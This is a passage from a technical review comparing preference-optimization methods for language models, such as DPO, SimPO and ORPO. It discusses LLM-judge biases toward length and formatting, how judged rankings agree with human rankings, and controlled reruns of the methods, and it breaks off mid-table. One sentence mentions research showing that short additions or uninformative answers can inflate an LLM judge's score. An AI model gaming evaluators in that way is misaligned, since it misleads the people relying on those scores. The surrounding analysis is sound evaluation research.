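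The two sets of IFEval scores differ greatly, though both are plain percentages. The eight Mistral-Base models that Hugging Face tested scored between 44.0% and 51.3%, while Liu and colleagues report 8.0% to 12.9% for the same methods. KTO, for example, scored 47.8% in Hugging Face's tests and 12.9% in theirs. Missing markers are a likely cause, though training may also have differed. Hugging Face lists two versions of another Llama-3 chat model. The one tested with the markers scored 55.1%, and the one tested without them scored 39.8%.

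This makes ORPO's lead on Mistral-Base doubtful, because the lead comes mostly from IFEval. The ORPO model may handle an unfamiliar prompt better without following instructions better in normal use. Hugging Face's list has no score for that model, so it can't be used to check this.

The overall rankings agree fairly well on the base models. The correlation between the averages of Liu and colleagues and those of Hugging Face is about 0.7 on both, and SLiC-HF leads both lists for Llama-3-Base. (The averages themselves aren't comparable, because Hugging Face rescales several tests so that guessing scores zero and uses only the hardest MATH problems.)

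On Llama-3-Instruct, the two rankings have a correlation of only 0.07 over the eight methods they share. Hugging Face's ranking puts SLiC-HF first and SimPO seventh. Its correlation with the LC order is −0.88, past the threshold of about 0.74 for eight methods, while the scores of Liu and colleagues gave a weak positive correlation for the same setup. A ranking can therefore depend on the evaluator's choices even when the evaluation has no judge.

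### Does the judge reward style, or do the tests measure different abilities?

If a judge prefers SimPO's answers but the model does no better on questions with known answers, the judge may be rewarding style. The Instruct setups are the best evidence for this. On Mistral-Instruct, SimPO raised the LC win rate from 17.1% to 32.1%, while the average score on questions with known answers fell from 34.9% to 33.7%.

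But preference training isn't meant to raise MATH scores, and learning to write more helpful chat answers doesn't teach a small model to solve competition problems. *Uni-DPO* (Peng, 2026) reports mathematical results separately from chat results. By this reasoning, flat scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA are not evidence against the judge. GPQA could hardly separate these models anyway, since guessing gives 25% and no model scores above 33%.

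An older set of six checkable tests in the SimPO paper shows how much the choice of tests matters. Meng and colleagues ran the same nine methods on MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), ARC (science questions), HellaSwag and Winograd (common sense), and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The correlation between LC win rate and the average over these tests is as follows:

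| Setup | All six tests | Without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | −0.78 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | −0.88 | 0.55 |

With all six tests, the models the judge rates highest appear to be the weakest, and both correlations are significant. Without the mathematics test, GSM8K, these models tend to do better than the others, though the correlation of 0.55 is below the significance threshold. The two Mistral setups give positive correlations, 0.27 and 0.60, even with GSM8K included.

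A fine-tuning term in the training loss may explain why the results in mathematics are different. On Llama-3-Instruct, the four methods with this term (RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO) score between 64.6% and 67.4% on GSM8K, close to the SFT model's 68.7%, while the other five score between 43.9% and 58.2%. The same four also lead on Llama-3-Base. Meng and colleagues suggest that the term is why ORPO keeps its accuracy in mathematics, and the results on the Llama models fit that explanation for all four methods.

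These four methods also have the four lowest LC win rates in both Llama setups. On Llama-3-Instruct, three of them raised the SFT model's 26.0% by less than three points. These methods may have kept the SFT model's mathematical ability mainly because they changed the model less. The negative correlation would then reflect a trade-off in training, and it could appear even with a judge that had no bias toward style. The correlation also rests largely on a contrast between two groups of methods, so it is weaker evidence than nine separate data points would be.

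The explanation is incomplete. On Mistral-Base, the GSM8K score fell from 28.1% to 4.8% with RRHF, which includes the fine-tuning term, and rose to 38.5% with KTO, which doesn't. Meng and colleagues also mention the training data, the training settings and mismatched chat markers as possible causes of the losses in mathematics.

Other abilities improved. On Llama-3-Base, SimPO raised the TruthfulQA score from 45.3% to 59.5%, the largest gain of any method in that setup. Meng and colleagues think the preference data may include examples that emphasize truthfulness. If a judge preferred SimPO's answers because they were more truthful, it would be rewarding substance, but TruthfulQA doesn't measure whether the answers in AlpacaEval 2 are true.

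IFEval provides better evidence for the view that judges reward style, because chatbot users want the model to follow instructions. In Liu and colleagues' results, eight of the nine methods lowered the IFEval score on Mistral-Instruct, and seven lowered it on Llama-3-Instruct. But within each setup, methods with higher LC win rates tended to score higher on IFEval.

Hugging Face's prompts include the markers, so its scores are probably closer to normal use. On Llama-3-Instruct, they give the opposite result. SimPO ranks first on LC win rate but has the lowest IFEval score of the eight tested methods (65.0%), while SLiC-HF ranks last on LC win rate and has the highest IFEval score (74.0%). With about 500 prompts, a nine-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. So on this model, the judge favoured methods that were worse at following explicit instructions.

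The judge may still have been right about the answers it saw, since it can reasonably prefer a clear and complete answer from a model that is worse at counting words. But a developer whose users depend on exact formats should give more weight to IFEval than to the LC win rate. A developer building a mathematics tutor should look at GSM8K and MATH separately, because an average over six tests can hide a large loss on either.

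## Whether judged win rates agree with human rankings

In some setups, LLM judges and benchmarks with checkable answers rank preference optimization methods in almost opposite orders, and neither can show which order better reflects the quality of chat answers. Human preferences are the obvious way to decide, so researchers test a judged benchmark by comparing its ranking of models with a human one, usually from votes on Chatbot Arena.

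### From 0.94 to 0.98

The main defence of the LC win rate is that it agrees closely with human rankings. Dubois and colleagues compared the rankings of 38 models that appeared on both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. The raw win rate had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the Arena, and the LC win rate had one of 0.98, the highest they knew of for any benchmark. With this many models, a model's places in the two lists typically differ by almost four at a correlation of 0.94 and by about two at 0.98.

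Both correlations are high, but the improvement is less certain than it looks. Dubois and colleagues tested it with a bootstrap, which redraws the data many times to see how much a result varies by chance. The p-value was 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. They had also used this correlation to help choose among three length corrections, which tends to make the chosen correction's score slightly too high.

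### A later test with 23 models

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, repeated the comparison with 23 models, from the small Gemma-2-2B to Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used the Arena's April 2025 style-controlled ranking, which adjusts the votes for length and formatting, and gave results for the ordinary ranking in an appendix.

Their results need careful reading, because they report each benchmark both alone and in combination with IFEval. For the combined figure, they averaged a model's rank on the benchmark with its rank on IFEval. Only the figures for a benchmark alone show how well that benchmark agrees with the Arena:

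| Benchmark | Alone, style-controlled Arena | Alone, ordinary Arena | With IFEval, style-controlled Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw | 0.761 | 0.839 | 0.891 |
| AlpacaEval, LC | 0.746 | 0.815 | 0.925 |
| Arena-Hard, raw | 0.905 | 0.936 | 0.946 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 0.882 | 0.857 | 0.936 |
| IFEval, loose grading | 0.919 | 0.893 | – |

Used alone, the length-controlled win rate does not agree with either version of the Arena ranking better than the raw win rate does, so the benefit reported in 2024 did not reappear. The differences are too small to show that length control makes agreement worse. The combined figures, viewed without this comparison, would suggest that length control still helps.

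Every benchmark agreed less well with the Arena than it had at its own release, and the drop was largest for AlpacaEval and MixEval, a benchmark of questions with known answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the newer models are stronger and therefore harder to rank. Qwen-2-72B is fifth of the 23 models by LC win rate but fifteenth on the Arena, while Llama-3.1-405B is thirteenth by LC win rate and fifth on the Arena.

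### Why a high correlation says little about close contests

The models compared in a review of preference optimization are much more alike than 38 different chatbots. A typical comparison applies nine methods to one 8-billion-parameter model. Even a correlation of 0.98 over the chatbots would not show that a judge can rank the nine resulting models, because a correlation depends on how far apart the models are as well as on how accurate the benchmark is. Statisticians call this problem restriction of range.

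Suppose a benchmark score is a model's true strength plus an independent error. If true strength has a standard deviation of $s$ across the models and the error has one of $e$, the correlation between score and true strength is

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

In the next table, the error stays at 2 points and only the spread of the models' strengths changes. The last column assumes that strengths and errors are normally distributed.

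| Spread of true strength (points) | Correlation | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 19% |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 30% |

The benchmark is equally accurate in all three rows. Nine methods form 36 pairs, so it would put about two pairs in the wrong order in the first row and about eleven in the last.

These spreads are realistic. The LC win rates of the 23 models have a standard deviation of about 11 points. In the four original setups of the 2024 SimPO comparison, the standard deviation across the nine methods is about 3 to 6 points, part of which is sampling error.

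Eleven of the 23 models rank between 37th and 74th on the style-controlled Arena. When only these eleven are counted, the LC win rate's correlation with the Arena falls from 0.746 to 0.12, and the raw win rate's falls from 0.761 to 0.11. The correlation for Arena-Hard's raw score falls less, from 0.905 to 0.63. With so few models, a correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. But the high correlations across all 23 models clearly depend a lot on easy comparisons between strong models and weak ones.

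The calculation may understate how well judged win rates rank fine-tunes of one model. If a judge scores the tone of Llama models too highly, all nine fine-tunes of a Llama model gain about equally, and the error cancels in comparisons between them. Errors from length and formatting don't cancel, because preference optimization methods differ in how much they change each.

IFEval scores give a more direct reason not to rely on Arena correlations. Their correlation with the style-controlled Arena is 0.919, higher than that of either AlpacaEval score, so by this standard IFEval should be the better guide to methods. Yet in Hugging Face's tests of the Llama-3-Instruct models, SimPO had the lowest IFEval score of eight methods and the highest LC win rate. Two benchmarks can both correlate well with the Arena across a broad range of chatbots and still rank fine-tunes differently, so at least one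 of those rankings must differ from the one Arena users would give.

### SimPO's place on Chatbot Arena

Human votes on the fine-tuned models themselves would avoid the problem, but few of these models have been on the Arena. The best-known exception is Gemma-2-9B-it trained with SimPO. Meng and colleagues report that it ranked first there among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

The model's ranking by human users is evidence for the judged result. Users supplied their own prompts and did not know which model had written which answer. If SimPO had only trained the model to score well with GPT-4 Turbo, its answers should not have done so well with people.

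But this single score for one model can't show how SimPO ranks against DPO or any other method. That comparison would require training the same Gemma model on the same data with each method and collecting enough votes on every version. Gemma-2-9B-it was also a strong model before Meng and colleagues trained it, and the preference data may have contributed as much to the score as the loss did.

The same model also shows how far an LC win rate can differ from human rankings. Its LC win rate is 72.4%, far above those of all 23 models that Liu and colleagues compared, including GPT-4o (55.4%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (53.9%). On the Arena, however, the SimPO model ranked first only among small models. Training evidently raised its LC win rate more than its general standing with users would suggest. It may have improved most on the kind of short, simple request that AlpacaEval contains, or it may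 have learned features that the judge rates more highly than people do.

### Are people a clean standard?

Arena votes are also biased towards length and formatting, which is why LMSYS introduced style control. If voters and an LLM judge both reward length, a benchmark's rankings can match the Arena's partly because of that shared bias. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard" for this kind of reason, and note that internet users may give surface features more weight than factual accuracy.

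The correlations in the table partly fit this concern. Arena-Hard's raw score agrees better with the ordinary Arena ranking than with the style-controlled one, while its style-controlled score agrees better with the style-controlled ranking. AlpacaEval fits less well, because its length-controlled win rate also agrees better with the ordinary ranking.

Style control doesn't make votes a pure measure of quality, because length and formatting can reflect quality. A review that used the style-controlled ranking as its standard would have to accept LMSYS's judgment about what counts as style.

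People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can match them. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, the newest from March 2026. On MT-Bench's expert votes, excluding ties, the best judge agreed with people 85% of the time, the same figure that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023. Judges have improved a great deal since then on questions of fact. On JudgeBench, whose answer pairs are labelled for correctness, GPT-4o chose the right answer 67% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%, but on MT-Bench they scored 83% and 85%. MT-Bench's experts agreed with each other on 81% of non-tied votes, which leaves little room for a better judge to score higher.

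Norman and colleagues warn that even 85% exaggerates how well judges do, because some agreement happens by chance. They use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The 21 judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench. Correcting 85% agreement for chance gives a kappa of 0.70 if there are two equally common verdicts. The judges' kappas are lower than that, probably partly because ties count towards kappa but not towards the percentage.

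A judge that agrees only moderately with humans on single verdicts can still rank models well, because random errors largely cancel over 805 prompts. A consistent preference for long answers doesn't cancel, however many prompts the benchmark has.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, using the social sciences' distinction between reliability (repeated measurements agree) and validity (they measure what researchers intend). Researchers have mostly defended LLM judges by showing that their scores correlate with human scores. This correlation, called convergent validity, is evidence that a judge is valid only if the human scores are valid themselves.

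Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that human ratings are a reliable standard for testing LLM judges. Studies of text generation often define their criteria vaguely or not at all, so annotators interpret them differently. LLM judges have the same problem. In one widely used set of human ratings for summaries, annotators graded fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing several summaries. Later studies checked LLM judges against those ratings but used different definitions of fluency, used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and showed the judges summaries one at a time or in pairs. A correlation between such scores doesn't show that the judge and the annotators assessed the same quality.

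Research on Chatbot Arena found that some companies had better access to its data and could test models privately and publish only the results they liked. This weakens the Arena as a standard for commercial chatbots in particular. It matters less for comparing academic fine-tunes, few of which appear there.

Chehbouni and colleagues add two concerns about the judges. One is preference leakage, in which a judge favours a model because its training data came from a model closely related to the judge. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are both susceptible, and models trained on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings are an obvious case. The other is manipulation. Several research groups have found short additions to an answer that inflate a judge's score, and researchers have shown that even uninformative answers can score highly.

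The position paper collects problems without measuring how much each one matters. It shows that agreement with people is weaker support for judged win rates than it sounds, but not that the published rankings of DPO variants are wrong. Anyone who rejects both LLM judges and human votes also needs another way to assess open-ended answers.

### Length bias in newer judges

New comparisons can use better judges than GPT-4 Turbo, but tests published in 2026 disagree about whether these still favour length.

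Norman and colleagues report the most favourable result, with almost no sign of length bias. The correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's verdict was no higher than about 0.01 for any of the 21 judges. That is suspiciously low. Answers that leave out something important tend to be both shorter and worse, so even an unbiased judge should choose the longer answer somewhat more often. The way the measure was computed may partly explain why the values are so close to zero for every judge. Norman and colleagues limit the finding to a single set of judging instructions.

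Controlled pairs provide a clearer test, because the experimenter decides what the extra words contain. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded copy of the other, about 2.8 times as long, with more elaboration but no new facts. An unbiased judge should call these ties. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. For comparison, Soumik did the same with pairs that had the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, the notation that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type:

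| Judge | Preference for longer answer | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the sampling error of a length score can be as large as 0.14, so neither GPT-4o nor Claude Sonnet 4 clearly favours longer or shorter answers. The other three judges favour longer ones. All five preferred a complete answer to a truncated one in 88 to 100% of cases, so they could recognize when extra length was useful.

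Four of the five judges prefer Markdown more strongly than they prefer longer answers. Two human annotators showed only a weak preference for Markdown, choosing it 57% of the time on 30 pairs, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. Two annotators are very few, but the gap suggests that a benchmark that corrects only for length may leave a larger bias uncorrected.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, used a harder test. They took pairs of answers that people had already ranked and had a language model make the worse answer longer and the better one more concise. They then measured the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting. It was 66.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 30.5% for o4-mini, 22.5% for DeepSeek R1, 13.0% for Kimi K2 and 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

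Some of these reversals may have nothing to do with length, because rewriting can change an answer's quality and judges are not perfectly consistent. Across all twelve biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong, but also 291 from wrong to right. Still, the differences between judges are large. Newer judges are generally less biased towards length than GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but a team can't assume a recent judge is free of the bias without testing it. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of the judges in these three studies.

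### How well corrections work

Soumik tried nine strategies for improving language-model judges, including step-by-step reasoning, a list of criteria and showing each pair in both orders. A combination of these raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench pairs from 58.0% to 69.5%. No strategy reduced length bias in all the judges, though step-by-step reasoning somewhat reduced the preference for Markdown.

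Retraining the judge has a larger effect. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs in which the worse answer had an attractive but irrelevant feature, such as extra length or a confident tone. Across all twelve biases, the share of correct verdicts that such features overturned fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. Similar training without those pairs reduced it only to 20.7%. The judge trained with the pairs did slightly worse on some general tests than the one trained without them, so including them may slightly reduce accuracy.

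The remaining option is to leave the judge alone and correct its verdicts afterwards, as the LC regression does. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) tests that approach on single verdicts. It compares the judge's stated confidence with human choices, separately for pairs in which a given answer is the longer or the shorter one, and reports the largest error. CallM, the paper's own method, learns from human labels where the judge tends to be wrong. Temperature scaling also uses human labels, but it only makes the judge more or less confident overall and takes no account of length. The errors, in per cent, were as follows:

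| Data | Uncorrected | Length control | Temperature scaling | CallM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 16.2 | 13.2 | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| Multilingual user votes | 16.1 | 14.5 | 12.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety-related prompts | 22.5 | 21.2 | 19.8 | 5.6 |
| RewardBench | 13.1 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| MT-Bench | 16.2 | 14.6 | 18.3 | 13.5 |

Length control reduces the error on every data set, but usually only slightly. The test is a severe one, though. Temperature scaling doesn't use length, yet it does better than length control on the first three data sets, so much of the error there must come from general overconfidence, which length control wasn't meant to fix. The test also treats human votes as correct, including any preference for longer answers, whereas the LC win rate is meant to remove the effect of length.

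CallM's advantage is large on the three biggest data sets and small on MT-Bench, which has only 709 comparisons to learn from. To use CallM for a new comparison of DPO variants, a team would first have to collect human votes on similar answers, and the reason for using an LLM judge was to avoid that expense.

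## Controlled reruns of many methods under one setup

Retraining every method from the same model on the same data removes most of the differences between papers. The 2024 SimPO comparison and the 2025 survey with six checkable benchmarks both did this with nine methods. Five other groups added more controls by matching the training stages, examining the components of the losses separately, searching wider ranges of settings or repeating runs with new random seeds.

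### Matching the training stages

ORPO is hard to compare with DPO because its original form combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage and has no $\beta$ to tune. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) gave ORPO the same two stages as DPO and dropped the fine-tuning term from its loss. On Llama-3.1-8B this raised ORPO's LC win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. When they added the separate fine-tuning stage but kept the fine-tuning term, ORPO reached only 13.4%. Adding a $\beta$ brought a further gain of 3.5 points in their main experiment.

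That experiment covers eight methods, with at least six values of $\beta$ each and, for most methods, three or four learning rates. DPO, IPO, SimPO and the modified ORPO have pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are less common methods with what Gorbatovski and colleagues call pointwise losses. These have separate terms that push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. (Cal-DPO also contains a pairwise term, so the division isn't perfectly clean.)

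The Llama models learned from UltraChat and UltraFeedback. To check the results without a judge, the team also trained Qwen2.5 models on worked solutions to mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy over six tests. All scores are in per cent:

| Method | Loss | LC, Llama 3B | LC, Llama 8B | LC, Llama 8B, mean of best three runs | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
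| SFT model | – | 5.0 | 10.3 | – | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO, modified | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
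| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On the 3B model, all eight methods score within 1.1 points of one another. On the 8B model, every pairwise method scores at least 3.6 points higher than every pointwise method, but the four pairwise methods are within 1.4 points of one another. Each of these scores has a standard error of about 0.8, so the experiment can't rank the four.

The fifth column shows how easily the ranking of these four methods changes. ORPO ranks first by each method's best run but last by the average of each method's best three. The best score from about two dozen runs partly reflects luck, especially when the benchmark used for the final score was also used to help select the run.

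The evidence is stronger for the gap between the pairwise and pointwise methods. Of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, this split gives the largest difference on the 8B model, for a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. The p-value assumes that someone chose the split before seeing the scores. But the same gap appeared on Mistral-7B, on the Qwen 14B mathematics tests, and on MT-Bench with a different judge, Kimi K2.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

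Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap by what happens when both scores for a prompt rise or fall together. Adding a constant to both doesn't change their difference, so a pairwise loss stays the same. A pointwise loss usually changes. For ASFT with $\beta = 1$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, its rate of change is

$$\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l) - 1$$

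If $r_w$ is 3 and $r_l$ is 1, the answers are already in the right order, but the expression equals 0.68, so lowering both scores by the same small amount would still reduce the loss. Training pushes $r_w$ up and $r_l$ down, but the push on $r_l$ is far stronger (0.73 against 0.05), so the pair's average score tends to fall. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this uses capacity the model could have used for harder pairs. In a toy experiment with very small networks, the gap appeared only when the data contained such shared shifts and the network was of intermediate size. This pattern fits the results for the 3B and 8B models, although a network with three hidden units is very different from a language model.

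The distinction is of little help to someone reading a review, since DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are all in the same group. KTO scores answers one at a time, so it would probably belong with the pointwise methods, but the experiment did not include it.

### Which components raise the win rate

In *RAINBOW PO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) split the losses into components and added each one to DPO separately. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own answers, labelled by the reward model ArmoRM, and measured AlpacaEval 2 win rates with two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

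One component needs a formula. SimPO replaces DPO's reference model with a fixed margin, and Zhao and colleagues mix the two. With $a(y)$ for the average log probability per token under the trained model and $a_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the same average under the reference model, they put this expression inside the logistic function:

$$\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] \;-\; \alpha\beta\,[a_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - a_{\text{ref}}(y_l)] \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,\gamma$$

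Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives SimPO, and setting it to 1 gives DPO with length normalization. Another component, contextual scaling, changes the weight of a pair according to how uncertain the reference model is about the text. The table shows how each addition changed the win rate, in points:

| Starting loss | Addition | LC, GPT-4 Turbo | Raw, GPT-4 Turbo | LC, Llama-3-70B | Raw, Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
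| DPO | length normalization | +2.4 | +0.1 | +3.6 | +1.0 |
| DPO | IPO's squared error | −2.4 | −3.2 | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| DPO | margin | −0.2 | −2.4 | +1.2 | −1.6 |
| DPO with length normalization | mixed reference | +3.2 | +3.5 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| DPO with length normalization | contextual scaling | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| DPO with length normalization | fine-tuning term | −4.4 | −3.7 | −1.0 | 0.0 |

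Length normalization shortened the answers from 2,169 characters to 1,942 on average. It improved results under both judges, mainly on length-controlled (LC) win rate. The mixed reference added more than three points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and almost nothing with Llama-3-70B. The raw win rates have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so several of the smaller changes could be noise.

The components also interact. Without length normalization, the mixed reference lowered the length-controlled win rate by 1.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. A review that treats a component's benefit as fixed would therefore mislead a developer who adds that component to a different loss.

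Zhao and colleagues assembled RainbowPO from length normalization, the mixed reference and contextual scaling. Together with a change in the learning-rate schedule, these raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 51.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the raw win rate rose by only 1.7 points, about one standard error.

They also compared complete methods, first after one pass through the data and then, for three methods, after three passes:

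| Method | Epochs | LC, GPT-4 Turbo | Raw, GPT-4 Turbo | LC, Llama-3-70B | Raw, Llama-3-70B | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPO | 1 | 48.1 | 42.5 | 61.4 | 54.6 | 1,683 |
| SimPO | 1 | 48.0 | 41.2 | 61.9 | 54.2 | 1,730 |
| DPO | 1 | 38.0 | 37.4 | 55.5 | 54.0 | 1,989 |
| KTO | 1 | 35.6 | 33.2 | 55.9 | 51.7 | 1,876 |
| IPO | 1 | 34.8 | 34.5 | 52.7 | 50.9 | 1,956 |
| CPO | 1 | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.3 | 54.8 | 2,155 |
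| ORPO | 1 | 22.9 | 22.6 | 48.4 | 45.9 | 1,914 |
| RainbowPO | 3 | 51.7 | 47.9 | 63.9 | 59.7 | 1,878 |
| SimPO, retuned | 3 | 48.4 | 44.6 | 60.9 | 56.5 | 1,843 |
| DPO, retuned | 3 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 60.1 | 58.2 | 2,284 |

After one epoch, SimPO leads DPO by ten points on length-controlled (LC) win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and by 0.2 points on raw win rate with Llama-3-70B as judge. More training and better settings add 5.7 points to DPO's LC win rate but only 0.4 to SimPO's, which cuts SimPO's lead to 4.8 points, and DPO moves ahead on Llama-3-70B's raw win rate. CPO again writes the longest answers of the one-epoch models and scores much higher before the length correction than after. It has the highest raw win rate of the seven under Llama-3-70B.

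ORPO's score is almost exactly the 22.9% that Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored before training. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ORPO matched DPO, but only after they changed its loss and tuned it, so the two results are for different versions of ORPO.

### The best run and the typical run

A developer who can do only a few training runs cares less about a method's best possible score than about its typical score. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) used about 86,000 GPU-hours to study typical performance. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO (DPO with length normalization) over a grid of settings. The training pairs concerned safety and helpfulness, and the test prompts came from a different data set, as they would after a model's release. A reward model scored the answers, which were limited to 256 tokens.

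The best runs of DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO performed similarly. DPO's answers scored higher than the SFT model's on 60.7% of prompts, LN-DPO's on about 62% and SimPO's on about 64%. When the best runs were compared directly, SimPO won 51.1% of comparisons with DPO and lost 47.5%. SimPO's answers were also shorter, averaging about 92 tokens, compared with 120 for DPO and 101 for LN-DPO. If the reward model tends to score longer answers higher, as many do, that bias can't explain SimPO's narrow win.

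DPO falls further behind when methods are not run at their best settings. When Ahrabian and colleagues compared runs at the 75th percentile of each method's results, DPO won only 44.3% of comparisons with SimPO. Many DPO runs barely improved on the SFT model. A small $\beta$ gave DPO its highest scores but also its most variable ones.

They recommend starting with SimPO for this reason, which is a better argument for it than a small lead in best scores. The argument still depends on the hyperparameter grid. They tried five values of $\beta$ for DPO, up to 0.5, and a large $\beta$ keeps a DPO model close to its starting point. DPO would have looked more dependable if the grid had left out the large values. SimPO had 24 combinations of $\beta$ and margin, so it also had more chances to produce a high best score.

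### Twenty variants scored by exact answers

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) uses no judge. Its main experiment trains the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct on preference pairs that the model generated from GSM8K's training problems. It compares 20 losses, including DPO, with five runs of each. The score is the share of test problems for which the model's final answer is correct.

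DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven variants scored higher and eight scored lower. ORPO had the highest score, 53.9%, and SimPO had the lowest, 38.2%.

With so many comparisons, some variants would seem to beat or trail DPO by luck. At the usual 5% threshold, 19 independent tests of methods that are really identical would produce at least one "significant" result with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 0.62$$

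The Bonferroni correction limits false positives from running many tests by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/19 \approx 0.0026$. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points has a p-value of 0.013, which would be significant in a single test but is not after the correction. At the corrected threshold, no variant is significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO is significantly worse.

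Li concludes that changing the loss gains about one point and that developers can safely use ordinary DPO. The experiment is too small to support such a low figure. DPO's five runs have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a variant would have needed a lead of roughly six points to be confirmed as better. Li states that the design has an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but it failed to confirm a four-point difference.

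Li found that a software bug had kept the random seed from changing the order of the training data, so many supposedly separate runs were identical. In the 20-loss experiment, 12 of the losses had the same final training loss for all five seeds, yet the accuracy figures vary for each of the 12. These results are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear what the reported spread measures.

Li then fixed the fault and retrained five methods with three seeds each. IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and every IPO run beat every DPO run. Three runs per method is a small sample, but a consistent three-point lead is hard to reconcile with the claim that the choice of loss changes results by only one point.

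### SimPO's settings and its reversal at 7B

SimPO's last place may be due more to its settings than to its loss. Li writes that every variant received its published default settings, but the appendix lists a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a margin $\gamma$ of 0.5 for SimPO, while Meng and colleagues advise a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5.

This raises the target lead in average log probability, $\gamma/\beta$, to 5, from 0.12 and 0.8 in the two Mistral setups of the SimPO paper. To reach that target, a typical token in the preferred answer would have to be about 148 times as probable as one in the rejected answer.

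As a result, SimPO hardly distinguishes between pairs the model has learned and pairs it hasn't. Apart from a constant factor, the weight of a pair in training is

$$\sigma\big(\gamma - \beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)]\big)$$

With Li's settings, the weight falls only from 0.62 to 0.60 as the lead grows from 0 to 1. With the settings Meng and colleagues used for Mistral-Instruct, it falls from 0.57 to 0.10. Li's SimPO runs therefore kept giving almost full weight to pairs the model already ranked correctly. The sweep by Gorbatovski and colleagues suggests that a $\beta$ that suits one method can suit another badly. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, the best $\beta$ was 0.1 for DPO and 20 for SimPO, the largest value they tried.

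At a larger model size, however, SimPO came first with the same settings. Li also trained the 7B version of Qwen 2.5, using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the whole network. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K. Strict scoring accepts only an answer in the expected format, while flexible scoring also looks for a number elsewhere in the text.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
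|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Instruct model | 31.2 | 75.8 | – |
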